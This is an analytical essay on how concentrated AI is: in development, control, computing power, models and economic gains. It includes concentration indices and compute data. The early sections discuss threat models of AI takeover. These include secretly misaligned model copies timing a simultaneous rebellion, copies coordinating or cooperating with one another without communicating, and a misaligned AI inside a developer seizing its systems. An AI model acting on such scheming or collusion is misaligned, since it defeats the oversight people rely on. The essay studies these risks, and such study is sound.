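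If the agents in a patchwork belong to two hundred firms in thirty countries, development is distributed, but only the group as a whole has general ability, so no test of a single model would detect it. Tomašev and colleagues would instead look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. General ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks. Humans might be members too, and if they did only narrow jobs while the AIs set the goals, the researchers would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

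Whether a patchwork of agents counts as one actor depends on how it is organised. Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups of agents to corporations, which can have aims of their own, and others to financial markets, where prices coordinate people who each pursue their own interests. Unlike a corporation, a market could not plan to take over a country, although it could still ruin one.

### Barnett's argument about a unified AI

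Barnett separated development, provision and control partly to assess the common worry that all powerful AIs could in effect merge into a single agent with a single goal. If that goal conflicted with human values, the agent might violently seize control of the world.

Barnett assumes that a unified AI takeover requires unified control, in which one AI agent directs all the powerful AI systems. When control is diffuse, he argues, many users direct AIs to different tasks and goals, partly by fine-tuning them, which makes the AIs less likely to pursue one objective together. He concludes that a unified takeover is much less likely in such a world, even if a few firms develop or host all the models.

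This claim is about relative risk. To refute it, a critic has to show that diffuse control reduces the risk less than Barnett thinks, and imagining a single takeover under diffuse control does not show that.

### Whether AIs need unified control to take over

An agent formed by merging many AIs has unified control almost by definition. But AIs could also take over as a coalition whose members keep their own goals and join because they expect a share of the gains. Copies of one model might also act together without a leader or an agreement. Hubinger argues that if many copies were secretly misaligned in the same way, each could wait until a rebellion was likely to succeed, and they could all rebel at once.

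*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether copies can coordinate like this. Copies of thirteen models played single-round games without communicating, and each copy was told only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 meant the result matched a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a score of 1 meant the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in almost all cases, and Gemini reached 1 in five of the seven types of game.

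Smaller open-weight models did much worse when the two players had to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5, probably because copies with the same information tend to make the same choice. Most models also did poorly in larger groups, scoring below 0 in nearly every type of game when four to six agents played in two teams with three possible actions. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini or GPT in teams because it was too expensive.

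*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model was told how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it stopped cooperating above that level. GPT-4o, an older model, chose more or less at random.

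The cooperation seems to have been mostly selfish. In their written reasoning, the models usually tried to maximise their own payoff, and at high similarity they often reasoned that the other player would choose as they did. Kundu and colleagues describe this with a number b, the probability that another player would make the same change of strategy. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. A player who switches from cooperation to defection can then expect

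1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b

This is no better than 3 once b reaches one half, so sufficiently similar players have no reason to defect.

Larger groups make this harder. Kundu and colleagues prove that, with n players and a payoff range of R, each player's equilibrium payoff is at most

R(1 − b^(n−1))

below the best that all of them could get by playing the same strategy. If b is 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5% of the payoff range for two players, 37% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The formula gives an upper limit and players may do better, but the guarantee is almost worthless for large groups. In the experiments, too, cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

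Copies would have to make matching choices to rebel at the same moment, and different choices to divide up the work afterwards. The better models did well at matching in pairs. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that copies can act together without a controller, but little evidence that large groups can. They are also weak evidence about future AIs, which may be more capable and able to exchange messages. Barnett's first premise holds for a merged agent but not for every takeover by AIs.

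### Whether different users give AIs different ends

Users clearly give AIs different tasks, but it is harder to tell how much of an AI's behaviour comes from its user's instructions and how much comes from training that it shares with other copies.

Current practice gives Barnett some support. A commenter in *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen* points out that people regularly have one copy of a model monitor another, although no sensible professor would ask a student to supervise his twin brother's exam. The commenter attributes this to current models basically doing the task they are given. If so, a copy that monitors for cheating works against an identical copy that cheats.

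A shared flaw can affect many copies of a model without collusion, and it may extend to models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

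How much of this agreement is surprising depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both, so each model's overall accuracy is 60%. If the models were independent and all questions were equally difficult, both would be right or both wrong on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). Because difficulty varies, they match in this way on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, even though neither model influences the other and they share no flaw.

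Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no excess correlation, because it classed any question that most of those models got wrong as difficult. The similarity appeared only once they added models from other companies. They could not tell from these two experiments whether the models in the full dataset were nearly independent or so alike that the method missed their similarity.

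In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure each pair's texts shared. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance and tempting wrong answers would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Tieman and Markou conclude that models from different providers do not necessarily fail independently.

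Mistakes on tests are only loosely related to goals, and the evidence about values is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated models' utilities, which describe how strongly a model prefers each outcome, and found that they became more alike as models grew larger, even across model families. It suggested that overlapping training data was the cause. However, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Sachdeva in which models judged everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. Each model's judgments were fairly consistent, but different models often disagreed. Both findings could be right, since models might agree that one outcome is better than another and still blame different people in a quarrel.

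These studies weaken the inference that copies of a model are independent because they have many different users. Users can give copies opposing tasks, as Barnett says, but the copies may still share tendencies that no user chose or knows about. None of the studies found that models share a hidden dangerous goal.

### What survives if a few firms develop AI

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's model has a dangerous flaw, and that 1,000 customers run copies of it. If customers' fine-tuning removes the flaw from 30% of the copies, there is still a 5% chance that about 700 flawed copies are in use. If the customers had instead trained 1,000 independent models, each with the same 5% chance of the flaw, about 50 would probably be flawed, and the chance of 100 or more would be less than one in a hundred million. The number of separately trained models therefore matters as well as the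 number of users, because concentrated development can keep the risk of widespread flaws high even when control is spread among many users.

A developer with the final say over a hosted model could change every customer's AI at once. Anyone who gained control of the developer's systems, including a misaligned AI working inside the company, might be able to do the same. This control can also be a safeguard. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers within hours, and a developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model could act as quickly. With an open-weight model, no developer can alter or recall copies already downloaded, so a shared flaw would remain in each copy until its user dealt with it.

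Barnett's argument does not cover AI that a company runs only for itself. If a laboratory has ten million copies of its best model doing research in its own data centres, outside users have no influence over what those copies do. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their frontier models, as employees have reportedly discussed, control of the most capable AIs would become more concentrated, even if billions of people kept using older ones.

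A narrower version of Barnett's claim still holds. Diffuse control lowers the risk of a unified takeover to the extent that users can change their AIs' goals and those AIs are together powerful enough to resist the ones that few people control. Concentrated development reduces this benefit, without eliminating it, by giving many AIs the same flaws and giving one company power over all of them. The claim concerns only a unified takeover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that a world of many independent AIs could instead lead to a long war between AIs in which humans are the "civilian casualty".

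## Measuring shares: concentration indices and the data on computing power

Once someone has chosen an axis and decided who counts as one actor, every actor has a share of the total. Economists have several ways to turn a list of shares into a single number, most of them developed for markets and incomes. Which of two lists counts as more concentrated can depend on the method used.

The *top-k share* is the combined share of the k largest actors. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the top-two share is 70%.

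The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It is 10,000 when one actor holds everything and close to zero when thousands of actors hold tiny shares. Squaring gives large actors extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

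The *effective number* of actors is the number of equally large actors that would give the same HHI, calculated as 10,000 divided by the HHI. The four firms have an effective number of 3.3, so by this measure the market is slightly more concentrated than one with four equal firms.

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. It is the average difference between two actors' holdings, taken over all pairs, divided by twice the average holding:

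G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is what actor i holds, n is the number of actors and x̄ is the average holding. The coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one actor among very many holds everything. For the four firms it is 0.25.

If the three largest firms are in one country and the fourth is in another, the countries' shares are 90% and 10%. The HHI rises to 8,200 and the effective number falls to 1.2, although no firm's share has changed.

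| Shares | Top-two share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 70% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| The same firms by country: 90 and 10% | 100% | 8,200 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Two actors with 50% each | 100% | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Four actors with 25% each | 50% | 2,500 | 4.0 | 0 |
| One actor with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 51% | 2,550 | 3.9 | 0.48 |

The top-k share does not measure how the largest actors divide their part. If two actors hold everything, the top-two share is 100% whether they split it 90 to 10 or evenly. The HHI differs between those two cases, but it can be almost the same for very different markets. A market of four equal firms and a market where one firm holds half and fifty small rivals share the rest both have an effective number of about four.

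The Gini coefficient is the least suitable of these measures for counting centres of power, because it is 0 for two equal actors and for a thousand. It also depends heavily on whether the analyst includes actors who hold nothing. If sixteen firms with no sales are added to the list of four, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.85, while the HHI stays at 3,000. A Gini coefficient for AI chips across all the world's companies would be close to 1 whether three or three hundred companies owned the chips.

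None of these measures depends on total computing power. If every firm's computing power triples, the shares stay the same, although each firm can now train much larger models. The measures also don't depend on which firm holds which share, so they would not change if the firms with 40% and 10% swapped places every year.

### Why a share is not a vote

Suppose three investors own a data centre together, with 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and every decision needs more than half. Any two of them can outvote the other, so the investor with 2% is as useful an ally as either of the others. Yet the HHI is 4,806 and the effective number is 2.1, which suggests that the third investor hardly matters.

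The *Banzhaf index* measures this kind of power by counting the winning coalitions to which each voter is critical. A coalition wins if it has enough votes, and a voter is critical to it if the coalition would lose without that voter. A voter's index is its count divided by the sum of all voters' counts.

The data centre's winning coalitions are the three possible pairs of investors and all three investors together. Both members of each pair are critical. Nobody is critical to the coalition of three, because the other two would still win. Each investor is therefore critical in two of the six cases, which gives it an index of one third.

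If one large investor now buys two percentage points from the other, the votes become 51%, 47% and 2%. The HHI rises only from 4,806 to 4,814, but the investor with 51% can win every vote alone. Its Banzhaf index is 1, and the other two investors each have an index of 0.

The Banzhaf index gives every coalition equal weight, although some may never form. If the investor with 2% in the first example is a subsidiary of one of the larger two, the parent company has 51% in practice. The index also needs a voting rule, and nobody votes on how to use most of the world's computing power. Amazon, for example, has no vote on how Google uses its chips. And the US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 even though other organisations owned the hardware that ran it.

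### Who owns AI compute

AI compute is the computing power of chips suited to training and running AI models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are often called *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres.

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced for sale or for their own use. Because the chips differ in speed, it converts them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch then assigns the chips to owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account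 for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' figures to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment.

The result is a well-documented estimate of who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership informally, so a data centre that belongs partly to outside investors may count entirely as the technology company's. It puts a significant minority of chips in an "Other" category. It usually counts chips from the date the seller records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Coverage is weaker before 2023, so the comparison begins in 2024.

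Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 25% of the total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design, and Meta roughly 10%. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 36%. If those three had equal shares and every other owner were tiny, the HHI would be about 1,160, with 8.6 effective owners. Any other division among the three would raise the HHI. If the chips are grouped by the owner's home country, the American share is at least the 71% that these five companies hold, so the HHI is at least 5,041 and the effective number of countries is below two. Ownership that looks fairly dispersed by company is therefore very concentrated by country.

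Chinese companies together owned just over 5% by this estimate, less than any of the leading hyperscalers. The figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch separately estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. With a world total of about 20 million, these chips would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%.

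In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) divides Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales of $107.6 billion into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, mainly smaller cloud companies and AI laboratories. The hyperscalers' share of these more recent purchases was 56%, well below Epoch's 71%. This does not show that their share of the world's compute fell, because Tunguz's figure covers Nvidia's sales in a single quarter, while Epoch's covers chips accumulated over several years, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

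### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. An index based on chip ownership therefore counts their compute under the companies they rent from.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) instead estimates compute use. It covers the five frontier developers with the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. It concludes that together they probably used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 10 to 15%.

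The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because much of their compute is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or, in Google's case, serve cloud customers. Epoch guessed that each company's frontier laboratory used roughly half of the compute the company owned.

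In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more detailed estimates for the same date:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
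| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Whether that is less than half the world's compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the developers' share was 51%. The May conclusion is therefore likely but not certain.

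An HHI for these developers also depends on the denominator. Among the five alone, the HHI is about 2,220 and the effective number is 4.5. As shares of the 16 million chips running worldwide, the five contribute only about 325 to the index. The rest of the index depends on how other users divide the remaining 62% of chips, which Epoch did not break down. Epoch says the likely users include smaller language-model companies, people who run open-weight models, and those working in areas such as robotics and biology.

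Use is also harder to define than ownership. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft the provider, in Barnett's terms, and either could count as the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns this compute according to each developer's accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to serve its models and books all the revenue, so Epoch counts that compute as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch does not count that compute as OpenAI's. Including or excluding such compute could change a developer's figure by 10 to 25%.

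The evidence is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

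The users of computing power can change quickly while its ownership stays the same. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Applying that transfer alone to the end-2025 estimates would raise the HHI among the five developers from about 2,220 to 2,360.

Growth could have a larger effect. Epoch gives a hypothetical example of two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years, and passes 80% within five. The share of compute that the cloud companies own could remain at 71% throughout. Epoch doubts that this growth could continue once the leading developers used most of the supply, because total chip production would then have to grow as fast as the developers' compute.

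### Where it is

Location matters because a government can regulate or seize hardware on its territory, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate from October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The other 18% is spread across the rest of the world. However those countries divide it, the HHI by location is between about 5,280 and 5,610, with 1.8 to 1.9 effective countries.

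The American share appears to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, reports that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Epoch traced the chips through customs records, which is possible because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before exporting them.

China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, which implies that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average one elsewhere. Counting chips would therefore make the world look less concentrated than counting computing power would.

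Counting data centres is even more misleading, because they differ enormously in size. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, which puts China fourth. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, would count the same as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though Epoch estimates that it has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

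Even H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit, because they measure a chip's maximum speed at only one type of arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips had improved more at running agents than in arithmetic speed. A company that bought mostly new chips could therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of the world's H100-equivalents.

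The American companies' 71% and the American territory's 72% measure different things, because American companies build data centres abroad and foreign companies can own chips in the United States. The two figures also cover different periods.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how far ownership and location can diverge. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services, and record which ones involve each country's companies or territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. In Vietnam, domestic companies have one position and the territory hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips for others. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link shows that the government has control.

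People can rent computers in other countries, so a country may use more or less computing power than it has within its borders, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. That is about 14% of Epoch's world total of 20 million. ChinaTalk reached nearly the same figure by two methods: adding up the chips China could have obtained, and working out how many its models would need. But it was confident only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten.

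At the time, ChinaTalk thought that Chinese companies rented more than a third of this compute abroad. If so, at most 1.9 million H100-equivalents were in China, or about 9% of the world total, which is consistent with Epoch's figure of 10%. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and estimated that compute rented abroad made up about a fifth of all Chinese compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

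On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict renting. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Chinese companies include any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese. If the government enforces the rule, China's share of use could fall while its shares of ownership and location stay the same.

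| Axis | Largest group | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Five American companies: 71% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Use | Five frontier developers: 38 to 51% at the end of 2025 | About 14% in April 2026, very uncertain |
| Location, compute added since 2022 | United States: 72% | About 10% |

All of the Chinese figures could be too low. Smugglers and the companies that buy from them have reasons to hide what they do, and China publishes little about its data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) also compares computing clusters by country, and it treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

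Concentration is greater further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 60% of AI compute, so Nvidia adds at least 3,600 to an HHI of chip designers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so an HHI of manufacturers would be close to 10,000. TSMC owns hardly any of this compute and does not choose what anyone uses it for, but if its factories closed, most of the growth in compute could stop.

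### Counting models, downloads and users

Compute is an input to AI development, and concentration can also be measured by output, using each developer's share of the models produced. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, which Epoch's researchers select by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025, a top-three share of 44%.

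The twenty organisations on Stanford HAI's list have an HHI of about 1,000 and an effective number of ten. The United States had 50 notable models in 2025, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. These seven places have an HHI of about 4,330 and an effective number of 2.3. As with the four imaginary firms, development looks much more concentrated by country than by organisation.

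These counts depend on how analysts assign a model to a country. Stanford HAI credits a country if at least one of the model's authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses only the location of the main organisation, and it includes every known model whose training took more than 10^23 operations, whether or not it is notable. Suppose a Chinese company makes ten such models, each with one co-author in Singapore, and nobody else makes any. China and Singapore would have ten each under Stanford HAI's rule, giving an HHI of 5,000, while China would have all ten under Our World in Data's rule, giving an HHI of 10,000.

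Both methods give a small model the same weight as a very large one. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database, dividing joint models among the countries involved. By this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. Poleg's measure better shows who can afford the largest training runs, while a plain count better shows how many places can produce a notable model. His measure also relies more on guesswork, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose many details of how they train their largest models.

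Downloads of open-weight models measure adoption, which is closer to provision than to development. One download can also represent many more users than another. Suppose hobbyists download laboratory A's model 900 times for personal use, while 100 hosting companies each download laboratory B's model once and serve it to 10,000 customers. A has 90% of the downloads, but B has 99.9% of the users. The HHI is high whether shares are measured by downloads or by users, but the dominant laboratory is different.

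Counting users by region comes closer to measuring practical control, but the result depends heavily on whether we compare regions or people. Suppose one region has 100 million inhabitants and another has a billion, and each has 50 million people who use AI equally often. Use is equal between the regions, with a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 5,000. But half the people in the small region use AI, compared with one in twenty in the large one. Across all 1.1 billion people, including those who never use AI, the Gini coefficient is 0.91.

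## Economic gains: who receives the value that AI creates

The *economic gains* from AI are concentrated to the extent that a few people, firms or countries receive most of the value it creates. The recipients may not be the companies that develop the models or own the chips.

Suppose a service is worth $100 to a user and costs $10 to supply. Each sale creates a surplus of $90, and the price determines how it is divided. A sole developer that charges $15 makes a profit of $5, or 6% of the surplus, and the user gains the other $85. If the developer charges $95, it keeps $85, or 94%. Development is equally concentrated in both cases, but at the lower price most of the gain goes to users, who may number in the millions.

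Gains from AI can be more concentrated than its development. If fifty companies train equally good models but all depend on one chipmaker, the chipmaker can raise its prices until it takes most of their profit.

As with the other axes, how concentrated the gains appear depends on whether we count firms, people or countries. A company with a million shareholders is one firm, but its profits go to a million people, many of whom may live abroad. The result also depends on whether we measure income, which is what someone receives over a period, or wealth, which is what they own at a given time minus their debts. A founder whose shares rise in value by $1 billion may have almost no income that year.

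| Form of concentration | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers against users | Profit as a share of the total surplus | Nobody records the most that each user would have paid |
| Firms | Each firm's share of the industry's profit | Omits wages and the benefits to users |
| Owners against workers | Profit share and labour share of national income | Ignores differences among owners and among workers |
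| People | The richest 1%'s share of wealth | Omits income from work |
| Countries | Share of world output | Counts output where people produce it, even if the owners live elsewhere |

### What decides the split between developers and users

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how quickly competition can change. When the first draft circulated in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. The top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked laboratory's best model.

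When products are this similar, a developer that raises its price loses customers to its rivals. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, sellers undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this, since prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In less than 20 months, OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% while improving its models. Yet sales were very concentrated, with OpenAI's products and the Microsoft products built on its models accounting for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. A developer can therefore have a large share of sales without receiving a large share of the surplus.

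Prices this low don't pay for training, which costs the same however many customers a model has. If customers' payments leave developers a combined $12 billion a year after running costs, and each developer has to spend $2 billion on training, the market can support six developers. If training costs then triple every year while the market doubles, after two years developers have $48 billion to cover training costs of $18 billion each, which is enough for only two. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

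One worry is that the AI market might "tip", as the markets for many digital platforms did. Investors would fund losses for years, most competitors would fail, and the survivors would raise their prices. One reason to doubt this is that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when other people join, whereas a social network becomes more useful with every member. But a laboratory with better internal models can develop its next model faster, an advantage most platforms lacked.

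Prices also depend on how easily customers can switch. If a rival offers an equally good service for $15, but switching would cost a customer $20 in time and new software, the current provider can charge up to $35. To make switching easier, Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces businesses use to access models, and subscriptions that cover several providers.

The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned public share sale, contains evidence on customers switching providers. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce their spending, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026). But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that existing customers were spending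 about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after allowing for those who left or spent less.

### What suppliers receive

Developers also share their revenue with suppliers, who can charge more if their products are scarce. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56% of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

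Anthropic kept much less. In the second quarter of 2026 it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, or under 9 cents per dollar, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Over the first half of the year it had an operating loss of $693 million. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in those six months, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Anthropic's position relative to its suppliers is improving quickly, so a comparison from 2026 may soon be out of date.

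The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that a new technology's developers have usually received only a minority of the profits it made possible. Railways, for example, did more for people who traded goods by rail than for the railways' owners and engineers. Customers of AI developers might likewise gain more than the developers.

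Energy can also be a bottleneck. American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states partly because of their oil. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that this share will rise soon.

The people who write the text that models learn from are in a weaker position. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition drives the price of information towards zero because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, so most of its value goes to those with the means to collect and process it. The paper proposes that writers, researchers and other contributors bargain as a group. Suppose a million writers' work is worth $1 billion to a developer, but losing any one writer's work would cost it only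 $10. A writer who negotiates alone can get at most $10, while all of them together could ask for up to $1,000 each.

Shared ownership makes it hard to work out how much each firm gains from AI. For example, when a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon may gain as the seller, as the owner of the chips and as an investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic's accounts also show how far income and wealth can diverge. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. Accounting rules count this rise as a loss for the company, although it made the investors richer. Anthropic's operating results alone would show no gains for those six months.

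Investors who share in an AI company's gains don't always control the company. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) describes a plan under which the seven co-founders direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, so they could outvote all other investors on those matters even if the others owned nearly all of the company's value.

### What happens if AI replaces labour

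Most people earn their living by working, so AI's largest effect on the distribution of income may come through wages. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all work.

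Their explanation depends on whether capital (everything productive except labour, such as machines and buildings) complements workers or replaces them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and workers' wages rose, which limited inequality. If robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

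Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when labour becomes relatively more expensive. In the standard model, with K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour,

capital income / labour income ∝ (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so as capital grows, its owners receive a smaller share of income. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, then grows a hundredfold while labour and technology stay the same. Its share falls below 1% if σ is 0.5 and rises to 87% if σ is 2.

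Most estimates of σ are below 1, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates. They expect sufficiently advanced AI to raise σ above 1, because people would no longer be needed to use additional machines.

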